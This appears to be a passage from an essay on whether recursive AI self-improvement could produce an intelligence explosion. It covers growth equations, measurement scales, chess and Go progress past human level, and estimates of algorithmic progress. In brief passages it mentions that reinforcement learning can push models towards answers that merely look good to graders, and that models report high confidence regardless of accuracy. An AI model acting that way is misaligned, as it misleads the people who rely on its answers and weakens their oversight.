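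As he discussed, the argument is complicated by the fact that evolution selects for offspring and only indirectly for intelligence. If intelligence became more valuable as our ancestors started to compete through language, alliances and tools, selection for it would have become stronger, and could have kept brains improving even though each gain was harder to produce. The fossil record shows the combined effect of rising difficulty and rising reward, which are difficult to separate. Accumulated culture also accounts for much of the gap between what humans and chimpanzees achieve, as Chollet and Chiang would both point out. So the evolutionary record is evidence against an extremely steep rise in difficulty below the human level, but it can't rule out one above it.

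The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor the philosopher Nick Bostrom has overcome the reasons for doubt. Those reasons include good ideas becoming harder to find, bottlenecks in self-improvement and physical limits on computing. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs stronger evidence than a few suggestive comparisons.

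Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has typically produced only linear improvement at intellectual tasks. In chess, for example, each doubling of computing power has added roughly the same number of points to a program's rating. If intelligence in general works like that, a machine would need exponentially growing resources to keep improving at a steady rate.

Thorstad is right that the burden of proof is on anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion. His last argument is weaker, because he compares an exponential input with a linear output and leaves out how the extra intelligence can contribute to research.

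### When exponential difficulty stops progress

A simple equation makes the missing comparison explicit. Let I be the intelligence of the AI that does the research. Suppose each unit of intelligence gained at level I costs e^(cI) units of research, where e is about 2.718 and the constant c sets how fast the cost rises. With c at 1, every extra unit of intelligence makes the next one about 2.7 times as expensive. Let W(I) be the research that the AI does in a year. Then:

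dI/dt = W(I) / e^(cI)

Anyone who believes that difficulty rises exponentially can accept this equation, but the outcome depends on W. If W grows only in proportion to I, the exponential in the denominator soon outgrows it, and I rises roughly as the logarithm of time. Each further unit of intelligence then takes nearly e^c times as long as the one before, so progress becomes very slow but never stops.

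Now suppose research output also grows exponentially, as e^(dI). The two exponentials combine:

dI/dt = e^((d−c)I)

If d is less than c, progress slows, because the research needed for each gain in intelligence grows faster than the ability to do it. If d equals c, intelligence rises at a constant pace forever, even though each unit takes far more research than the last. If d is greater than c, progress speeds up until the equation predicts infinite intelligence at a finite date.

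The next table shows how many years it takes to gain a given amount of intelligence when c is 1. Progress starts at one unit a year in every row.

| Research output at level I | 1 unit | 2 units | 5 units | 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 1.7 | 6.4 | 147 | about 22,000 |
| 1 + I | 1.1 | 3.0 | 31 | about 2,200 |
| e^(0.5I) | 1.3 | 3.4 | 22 | 295 |
| e^I | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| e^(1.5I) | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

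Difficulty grows at the same exponential rate in all five rows, but the time to gain ten units ranges from two years to about 22,000 years. We therefore can't draw a conclusion from exponential difficulty without comparing it with how quickly ability grows. Early progress is also a poor guide to later progress. The system whose output grows linearly gains its first two units sooner than the e^(0.5I) system, but takes more than seven times as long to gain ten.

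Whether it is reasonable to suppose that research output grows exponentially with intelligence depends on how intelligence is measured. If I is the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, the equation is the same as the fully automated growth model, with c in the role of β and d in the role of λ. In that model, each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers and raises I by the same amount, so the number of researchers grows exponentially in I by definition. Measuring intelligence on a logarithmic scale therefore makes both the difficulty of improving it and the growth of the workforce look exponential.

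Critics can still argue that d is smaller than c, for the same reasons that λ might be smaller than β, but they would need numbers to support the claim.

Sunehag makes a related point without assuming any particular curve. His criterion for recursive self-improvement is that each system helps to produce a successor that can make comparable further improvements more efficiently. Accelerating progress doesn't show that this criterion is met, because comparable advances can arrive faster even as they require increasing amounts of total work, if enough extra workers and shared knowledge become available.

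The slow cases also differ from the picture in Yudkowsky's early writing, in which self-improvement either explodes or flatlines. The forum post *Why AI may not foom* objects that people who run out of quick insights usually fall back on a slower, more exhaustive search, and that an AI could do the same. Its progress would then slow without stopping, much as in the upper rows of the table.

### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

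Comparing c and d still assumes that we know how to measure intelligence. Ord notes that people don't agree on what to measure. Benchmarks count the tasks a system can do, while Chollet has argued since 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system learns new abilities. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, they would still have to decide how far apart the systems are.

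Ord uses chess as an example. Researchers usually measure chess programs by Elo rating, which has risen roughly linearly. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in strength, since its odds against a fixed opponent become ten times better each decade.

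This weakens Thorstad's argument that exponential growth in computing power produces only linear improvement. If we measure chess ability by strength, exponential growth in computing power has produced exponential growth in ability. Chollet's claim that science advances linearly has the same weakness, because it depends on how one scores the importance of discoveries.

Test scores with a maximum are even more misleading. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) infers diminishing returns from scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Yearly gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But gains have to shrink as models approach 100%. A model that goes from 80% to 90% and then to 95% gains ten points and then five, yet it halves its errors both times. Returns to research may well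 have fallen over those years, but these scores can't show whether they did.

A change of scale can even turn a slowdown into an acceleration. In the table's case where output grows as e^(0.5I), intelligence, measured as I, rises ever more slowly. If we measure it as e^I instead, the same history becomes growth with the square of time, which gets faster every year. Neither scale is obviously wrong, so statements such as "progress is linear" or "returns are diminishing" mean little until someone says what the units are and why they matter.

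Some conclusions hold on any scale that ranks the systems in the same order, including which system is more capable and when each one appears. If an AI passes the best human researcher and, three years later, the combined ability of a whole laboratory, the gap is three years on every such scale. Multiplying the scale by a constant also preserves which of c and d is larger, because it changes both by the same factor.

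Ord also shows that in the most extreme kind of explosion, where one measure goes to infinity at a finite date, its logarithm does too, as does any other measure that grows without bound whenever the first one does. Growth that is merely faster than exponential may not look explosive on a different measure, since its logarithm may grow quite slowly.

If the two measures aren't linked in this way, even an infinite value can be an artefact of the measure chosen. Ord's example is a machine's average time between mistakes, which becomes infinite when the machine stops making mistakes at a certain kind of task, while its percentage of correct answers only reaches 100%. Other systems could still be far more capable at harder tasks.

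Measuring algorithmic efficiency avoids part of the problem because its units are physical, so nobody has to decide how much intelligence a doubling represents. This is a good reason to estimate returns to research in doublings of efficiency, as economists do. But these estimates do not establish how many doublings separate an AI that equals the best human researchers from one that is far beyond them.

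## Whether progress slows at the human level

Improving AI could become much harder at any level of ability, but many people expect this to happen at the human level. On this view, AI improves quickly while it catches up with people, and then progress slows down because people have nothing left to teach it. The feedback loop from self-improvement is weak while humans do most of the research and becomes strong only when AI can take over, which is about when the slowdown would begin.

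### What people can't supply

The case for a slowdown starts with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text that people wrote. A perfect predictor would continue a text much as its author did. If a physicist makes a mistake in the first half of an argument, the best prediction of the second half probably contains the mistake too. Beyond some point, called the imitation ceiling, more training on this kind of text makes the model a more exact imitator without making it better at physics.

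A model that learns by imitating human writing can become more capable than any one author. The most advanced models have trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, according to Scientific American, so a model can combine what specialists in distant fields know. Imitating many people can also cancel out their errors. If ten students make different mistakes in an exam, their most common answers may together score higher than any one student did. But neither effect helps much with a question nobody has answered, unless the answer is a new combination of known facts.

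Post-training has a similar problem. Developers can pay experts to write better answers for a model to copy only until the model is better than all of the experts. Ord lists training data among the things that could limit an intelligence explosion, because the available data leave out a lot of what people know in many fields, especially knowledge that depends on context or is hard to put into words.

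Models also need many more examples than people do. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, report that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. At the edge of a field, where only a handful of people have done the relevant work, a model may not have enough examples to learn from.

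Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of examples, but a person or a program still has to assign the scores. A person comparing two answers can only reward the better one if they can tell which it is. If graders pick the better answer 60% of the time and make their errors independently, a majority vote of about 65 graders is right 95% of the time. If they pick the better answer only 51% of the time, the same reliability takes nearly 6,800 graders. In practice it could be worse, because most graders fall for the same persuasive mistakes, and adding more graders doesn't help. Training then pushes the model towards answers that look good to people, whether or not they are good.

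A grader can often mark an answer without understanding it, so this last argument doesn't always hold. For example, a beginner at chess can't judge a champion's moves but can easily see who won.

### Rewards that don't depend on human ability

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself, is the best-known example. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a neural network that started with no knowledge of the game and played at random. For each position, the network estimated which moves were promising and who would win. A search procedure used these estimates to look several moves ahead, which usually produced better moves than the network's first guess. The training program then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the actual winner. The improved network helped the search find still better moves, and the cycle repeated.

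No step in this cycle requires a human example. The rules determine the winner, and the opponent gets stronger at the same rate as the player. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that after three hours of training, the program captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. After 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals of strategy. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A version that DeepMind trained on human games learned faster at first but ended up weaker, as one would expect if imitation limits how strong a program can become.

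The method also works for games other than Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied a slightly more general version, AlphaZero, to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and the champion shogi program after less than two. These times are short partly because 5,000 specialised chips generated practice games. AlphaZero also needed a separate network for each game. A network trained on chess can't play Go well (*Learning to Play*, 2026).

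Language models can't learn physics or programming by playing against themselves in quite this way, but reinforcement learning with automatic marking doesn't need human examples either. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts learns to solve it more often, and then starts to solve harder ones occasionally. It doesn't matter whether a person could have solved them.

Training by trial and error works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If it solves a problem once in a million attempts, almost every attempt gets the same mark, and the model learns next to nothing. Self-play avoids this because the opponent is always about as strong as the player. In mathematics, someone has to find or generate problems of suitable difficulty, and doing so may get harder as the model improves. This could slow progress, but there is no obvious reason why it would do so exactly at the human level.

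Training algorithms reduce an error or raise a score, and human ability enters that calculation only through the data or the grader, so nothing in the algorithms marks the human level. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise argues that human capabilities don't necessarily limit AI capabilities. Its clearest examples are board games, where programs passed the best humans long enough ago that we can see how they progressed afterward.

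### Chess and Go programs before and after they beat the champions

Some people have expected AI to race through the human range because the gap between an ordinary person and a genius is small on a broad scale of minds. *where the falling einstein meets the rising mouse*, a blog post about this argument, contrasts it with the historical findings of Katja Grace, who works at AI Impacts, a research group that looks for historical evidence about AI progress. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) reports that chess programs took about four decades to get from beginner level to beating the world champion Garry Kasparov, which IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997.

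AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) compares programs with humans by rating, because one match doesn't prove that a program is the better player overall. A program from 1957 seems to have played at about 800 Elo, a typical beginner's rating. In 2006 Rybka 1.2 reached 2902, above the highest rating any human had achieved by 2020 (2882). Programs therefore took about 49 years to go from beginner level to above the best human, although the early ratings come from unsourced charts.

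AI can take a long time to cross the human range without slowing down at the top, so checking for a slowdown requires comparing the rates of improvement before and after it passes the best humans. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the best program's rating rose fairly steadily between 1984 and 2018, based on data from a Swedish association that rated programs by playing them against one another. The best program gained about 58 points a year from 1984 to 2006, when it passed the top humans, and about 48 points a year from 2006 to 2020.

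Those gains include the effect of faster computers. But the association tested the best programs on the same type of machine for years at a time, so the gains from software can be examined separately.

| Years | Processor | Rating of the best program | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2007 | 1.2 GHz Athlon | 2709 to 2935 | 38 |
| 2008–2016 | 2.4 GHz Q6600 | 3238 to 3366 | 16 |
| 2017–2021 | 3.6 GHz Ryzen | 3406 to 3578 | 43 |

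These ratings show little sign that the human champion's level was special. The middle row shows slower gains just after programs passed the best humans, but it leaves out the 303-point jump between 2007 and 2008, when the association introduced a new machine and a much better version of Rybka at the same time. The average program gained about 120 points then, which is a rough estimate of the new machine's contribution. If we include the jump but subtract those 120 points, software gained about 35 points a year from 2007 to 2016, nearly as much as before. After 2016, it improved faster.

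The association's top rating almost stopped rising later, gaining only 8 points between 2021 and 2023. This may be partly because very strong programs mostly draw with each other, and Silver and colleagues note that draws compress the rating scale. Chessdom, a chess news site, charts further progress by Stockfish after 2021 on a different rating list. However, Kaufman (2021), in *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021*, found that rating gaps between conventional chess programs shrink by about a third when they play against a program of AlphaZero's type, and concluded that the progress was real but overstated. Either way, programs kept improving far beyond the human level. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* puts a leading program's expected win rate against the strongest human player in history at 98.8%.

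Go programs took more than 30 years to progress from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). The first program dates from 1968, and programs were probably better than human beginners by 1987, though the levels of early programs are informed guesses because they rarely played in human tournaments. In 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's highest-ranked player.

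Go programs improved much faster in the last stretch. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 had a rating of 3144, and the one that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 had 3739. AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, reached 5185. It played on four specialised chips, compared with 48 for the version that beat Lee, so the improvement didn't come from more powerful hardware during games.

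AlphaGo Zero showed diminishing returns as it trained, but its progress didn't stop near the human level. It took 21 days to reach the 4858 Elo rating of the version that beat Ke Jie, then gained only 327 more points over the next 19 days. By the start of those 19 days, it was already more than 1,100 points above the version that beat Lee Sedol.

### What the tests of 2025 and 2026 show

The time AI takes to cross the range of human ability varies a lot between tasks. AI Impacts (2020) found that image classification took only three years to go from untrained to trained human level. Language models have passed some expert levels even faster. In late 2023, researchers published GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. Margondai and colleagues report that models passed the experts within roughly a year. They find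 that, on tasks with clear instructions and answers that can be evaluated, AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to expert level or above in one or two years.

Contamination inflates some of these results. SWE-bench asks models to fix real faults in software. Models could often identify the faulty file from the description alone, and did so far more often for projects in the test than for other projects, which suggests they had memorised some of the material. The International Mathematical Olympiad is better evidence because its problems are new each year. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 in 2024, but experts first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems ran for days. In 2025 another of its systems scored 35, working in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit.

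Exams like these still can't show much about progress beyond the human level, because a model that outscores the experts soon approaches the maximum score. METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, has a related limitation, because METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person.

Open-ended tasks are more informative. Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 essay, describes one that Anthropic gives to its models: make a program that trains a small language model run as fast as possible. Anthropic expects a human researcher to need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Its models achieved these average speedups:

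| Date | Model | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 2.9 times |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 times |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 times |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 52 times |

The speedup doubled about every two and a half months before November 2025 and about every three months afterwards, so progress barely slowed after the models passed a fourfold speedup. But a fourfold speedup is only what one person can achieve in a working day, and a team of experts with several weeks might do far better. The company also ran the test on its own models.

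Unsolved mathematics problems are a more direct test of whether models can go beyond what people have written, because there is no known solution to copy. Clark describes an early attempt in which mathematicians used a system based on Google's Gemini to work on about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős. They got 13 solutions, one of which they tentatively considered mildly interesting to other mathematicians. This suggests that models can do more than imitate people, but one early project isn't enough to establish how much more.

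None of these results isolates the contribution of software. AI companies have been increasing the computing power they use to train models and the amount models use to reason before they answer. This growth could be sustaining progress that would slow on a fixed stock of chips. The chess ratings on unchanged machines are better evidence about software, but the programmers could still use increasingly fast computers to develop and test new versions.

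### Fields where a computer can't check the answer

Computers can easily check results in games, programming and much of mathematics. Ord notes that much of AI's recent progress has relied on such automatic checking, and thinks performance may plateau in fields without it. He doubts that current methods would overcome this problem even with unlimited computing power. Clark, who is much more confident about automated AI research, also accepts that mathematics and computer science may be unusually well suited to AI.

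The evidence from other fields is much thinner. The most useful test is probably OpenAI's GDPval, which Margondai and colleagues describe. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and experienced professionals compare the results without knowing whether a person or a model produced them. The best model of 2025 matched or beat the human expert in just under half of the comparisons. Performance roughly tripled from the 2024 models to the 2025 models, so the lack of an automatic check evidently didn't prevent rapid progress *towards* the expert level.

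Whether it prevents progress beyond that level is harder to test. Graders could in principle prefer the model's work every time, so the scores have room to rise. But the graders often disagreed even about work at their own level. If models become much better than the graders, a high score might mean excellent work or that the models have learned what professionals like to see.

There is some evidence that poorly chosen rewards teach the wrong thing. Margondai and colleagues cite studies in which language models reported 80–100% confidence in their answers, regardless of accuracy. One proposed explanation is that common training methods and tests reward a confident guess more than admitting ignorance. A computer can catch a wrong guess in arithmetic, but a wrong guess in legal advice may go unnoticed.

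Many fields are somewhere in between, because the right answer eventually becomes known. In one study, a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 difficult medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The comparison was unfair because the physicians were generalists who couldn't consult colleagues or search engines. People affiliated with Microsoft also ran the study. But it illustrates how, when the outcome is known, a system can be rewarded for a diagnosis that most doctors would have missed. Drug trials and economic forecasts also have outcomes that don't depend on anyone's understanding, but they produce far fewer results than a Go program playing against itself, and each result can take years.

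AI research belongs partly in this middle group. A computer can measure how fast a program runs or how well a model predicts text, so those parts of the work have the same advantage as mathematics, but deciding what to work on lacks it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even hard tests of machine-learning research consist of self-contained tasks with quick feedback, while real researchers must choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for an experiment to finish. According to Scientific American, people still decide which changes count as genuine progress.

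Even a choice of research direction can be tested, though, because developers can train a model with the new method and measure how well it performs. This takes chips and time, but nobody has to be cleverer than the AI that proposed the method to judge the result. A slowdown at the human level therefore seems less likely in AI research than in fields where expert opinion is the only test. The main risk is that developers will rely mostly on tests that a computer can mark. AI could then become far better at programming and mathematics while its judgement in other fields improves much less.

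## How fast algorithms have improved

If AI software keeps getting harder to improve, progress should have slowed unless research effort kept growing. Estimates of the rate of improvement for language models range from about 1.5-fold to 60-fold a year, largely because researchers count different things as progress.

### Two ways to measure progress

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of performance and track how much training compute developers need to reach it. The 700-fold fall for GPT-2 mentioned earlier took seven years, which averages about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, efficiency doubled about every nine months.

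This comparison works only if the target stays the same, even as the field advances. GPT-2 is very weak by 2026 standards, so the figure mostly shows how cheaply developers can now train a weak model.

The other method comes from economics. When a country's output grows faster than its labour and machinery can explain, economists attribute the rest to technology. As Cunningham and colleagues note, AI researchers conventionally do the same with capability. They estimate how much of the growth came from extra training compute and treat the remainder as algorithmic progress. This works for any measure of capability, including tests of finished products, but any error in the compute estimate carries over into the remainder. If researchers underestimate how much compute helps, they overestimate algorithmic progress by the same amount.

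### Studies up to 2024

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace compared the gains from better algorithms with those from faster hardware in fields such as chess, Go and factoring large numbers. The gains from algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) summarises several other studies of classical algorithms. The broadest, by Sherry and Thompson (2021), covered more than 100 families of algorithms, where a family is all the methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. Many families had stagnated, but for problems with a million items, 30–43% had improved faster than hardware did under Moore's law, which has chips doubling in power about every two years. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider tested programs that solve large logic puzzles. They ran 2019 programs on 1999 computers and programs from the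 early 2000s on 2019 computers, and both combinations solved about the same number of puzzles.

Progress in linear programming, a method for planning problems such as allocating trucks to deliveries, has slowed. Between 1988 and 1995, one widely used program became more than 1,000 times as fast, or about 2.7-fold a year. Between about 2001 and 2020, better algorithms made such programs only nine times as fast, or about 1.1-fold a year. These figures come from two studies that used different programs and problems, so the comparison is rough. It also leaves out problems that the old programs couldn't solve in a reasonable time. In one recent set of tests, 62% of the problems went from taking more than 24 hours to an average of 104 seconds in twenty years, with some help from faster hardware. Progress on easy problems can therefore slow down a lot while programs still get much better at hard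 ones.

The first well-known estimate for neural networks came from Hernandez and Brown in 2020. They rebuilt popular image classifiers and measured how much compute each one needed to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to more than a hundred image classifiers from a decade of research. They found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year. The full paper, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, concluded that algorithms had been roughly as important as growth in compute.

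Ho and Besiroglu's team then applied the same approach to language models, using 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on Wikipedia articles and a standard collection of news text. They started from a known formula for the loss of a model with N weights, trained on D words or pieces of words:

loss = E + a/N^p + b/D^q

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict every next word. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. To represent better algorithms, the team multiplied N and D by factors that grow at a constant percentage rate, which treats each year's better methods as equivalent to a larger network and more text. They then looked for the growth rates that best fitted the data.

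By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction per year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold reduction per year. Growth in compute still contributed more to lowering loss than better algorithms did. The estimate covers only pretraining.

Newer methods usually appear in larger models, so it is hard to tell whether the method or the size made a model better. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might cut the estimated total gain by about a factor of ten. The annual rate would fall by much less. A common figure for the total gain between 2012 and 2023 is 22,000-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. A tenth of that total would still be 2-fold a year.

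### Taking the improvements out again

A statistical fit doesn't show which inventions produced the gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested some of them individually in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained a small modern language model with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an alternative (usually an older one), and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Researchers call this an ablation.

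| Newer choice | Alternative | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the weights | Plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a formula inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| A simpler way of rescaling the signals | The standard way | 1.09-fold |
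| Newer schedules for the size of the adjustments | An older schedule | under 1.05-fold |

Each gain was under 2-fold, and the combined gain was even smaller than the table suggests. When the team put back four kinds of older component at once, they expected efficiency to fall 3.55-fold, but it fell only 1.33-fold. They attribute this to old parts working worse in a modern design than alongside other old parts. Combining separately measured improvements can therefore badly overstate total progress.

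The largest change tested was the move from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, can look back at all the earlier words directly. In these small-scale experiments, the full change from an LSTM to a modern transformer improved efficiency 7.9-fold. Published estimates suggest another 2-fold for "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the network for each word, about 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 76-fold. Even a 100-fold gain over eleven years is only about 1.5-fold a year.

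That left a gap of almost 300-fold between the experiments and the 22,000-fold estimate. To find out whether scale could explain it, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights for the transformers. The part of the loss that training can remove fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Ten times the compute therefore removed about 19% of this loss for a transformer and 14% for an LSTM. As a result, the transformer's advantage grew with scale, roughly doubling with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

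The other improvements, by contrast, gave about the same benefit at every size tested. A transformer with its post-2017 components removed had almost the same exponent as a modern one (0.089).

The team identified one more improvement that depends on scale. In an influential 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with growing compute budgets to use most of the extra compute for larger models and relatively little for more data. In 2022, the "Chinchilla" paper by Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion. The earlier advice was reasonable at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had tested, but got worse as budgets grew. The correction therefore mattered more to developers with larger budgets, although nobody knows how many of them had followed the 2020 advice.

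Extrapolated to a typical large training run of 2023, the results are:

| Source of the gain | Efficiency gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total (on a log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| From Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

This total corresponds to about 2.1-fold a year. It is still a factor of 6.5 below 22,000-fold, and the gap could come from data, inventions the team didn't test or errors in the extrapolation. Cunningham and colleagues quote 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, apparently from an earlier version of the work.

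The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument, because a large training run in 2023 used tens of thousands of times as much compute as these experiments. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, with the measured results held fixed at the small end, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold, or 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year. LSTMs might also do better at large scale if researchers spent years tuning them, as they have with transformers. But the measurements clearly show that the transformer's advantage grew with scale over the range tested, so it makes little sense to quote a rate of algorithmic progress without saying how much compute the developer has.

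### Why newer estimates are higher

The studies described so far mostly measure how well a model predicts text. But much of the effort since 2023 has gone into post-training, including the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason at length before they answer. Newer estimates are usually based on what finished models can do.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measured capability by METR's time horizon. They compared models within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same training methods. A 1% increase in training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 0.45%.

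A rough version of their calculation illustrates the remainder method. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the horizon grows 0.45% for every 1% increase in effective compute, effective compute must have grown almost 14-fold a year. If actual training compute grew about 4-fold a year, algorithms have to account for the remaining 3.5-fold. The 95% confidence interval is very wide, from 1.9-fold to 37-fold, and Whitfill and colleagues warn that two families of models may not be representative.

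In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI regularly updates, uses the same method. They assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The parameter k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of a model's algorithms. Across three generations of Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. To gain as much from compute alone, a developer would have to use about 6 times as much compute each year as the year before (e^(0.297/0.168)).

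Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it have large effects. The first two generations of Llama implied 5-fold and 4-fold improvements a year, but the third had a lower k and implied 20-fold. The team couldn't explain the difference and trusted the third result less, but had no good reason to drop it. Their full range is 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. Their central estimate was 9-fold when they followed the models with the best algorithms for their compute instead of the most capable models.

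In Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 estimates, put the rate at about 10-fold a year for all stages of development. Other estimates are lower. A forum post from the same month, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, quotes a 2025 guess of about 4-fold from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3-fold based on prices. The price-based estimate divides the fall in the price of using open models by the fall in hardware prices. It measures how efficiently models run, while the others measure how efficiently they are trained.

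The highest estimate, 16- to 60-fold a year, comes from a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. It is for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model had. A developer who is catching up knows that the goal is achievable and can often train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. The small model's total doesn't include the compute used to train the larger one, so the small model looks extremely efficient. The 2025 benchmark study left out distilled models for this reason.

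| Estimate | Method | Models covered | What counts as progress | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Compute needed to match GPT-2 | 2019–2026 | Pretraining of a weak model | 2.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical fit to 231 models | 2012–2023 | Pretraining | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | Ablations and published estimates | 2012–2023 | Pretraining, including data | at most 1.5-fold |
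| Gundlach and colleagues, large scale | Extrapolated experiments | 2012–2023 | Pretraining, mostly network design | 2.1-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Remainder, from time horizons | 2019–2025 | Pretraining, post-training and data | 3.5-fold (1.9 to 37) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Remainder, from benchmarks | up to 2025 | Pretraining, post-training and data | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | Informal estimate | up to early 2026 | All stages of development | 10-fold |
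| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Compute needed to match earlier models | recent models | Catching up with a known capability | 16- to 60-fold |

Estimates rise as the definition of progress gets broader, but part of the rise may be real, because the newer studies include reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Spread over two years, that alone would be a 3.2-fold gain each year. But reasoning models also take much more compute to run, because they generate a lot of text before answering, and counting only training compute leaves this out.

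### Better data instead of better algorithms

The word "algorithmic" may also be misleading. Millidge (2025) claims in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that a large fraction of what people call algorithmic progress over the previous three years or so was progress in data. He thinks very few changes of method had a massive impact, mainly reinforcement learning with automatic grading and "mid-training", an extra stage between pretraining and post-training, both of which he says depend heavily on the right data. He counts several refinements to network design as minor improvements, and perhaps also Muon, a newer rule for adjusting the weights. In his view, better data had a much larger impact than most of these changes.

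Millidge bases this on his experience in the field, not on an experiment. Patel and Han (2026) test it more directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by comparing the effect of updating the model with that of updating its data. They found that updating the data made the larger difference. They updated the model from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a much newer open model. The older data was a 2019 collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, open collections drew on the whole internet, and their makers trained classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model.

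Patel and Han themselves call it "naive" to conclude that most progress between 2019 and 2024 was better data engineering. The newer text collections are also far larger than the 2019 one, which had only about nine billion words and word pieces, so some of the benefit may come from having more text rather than from choosing it better.

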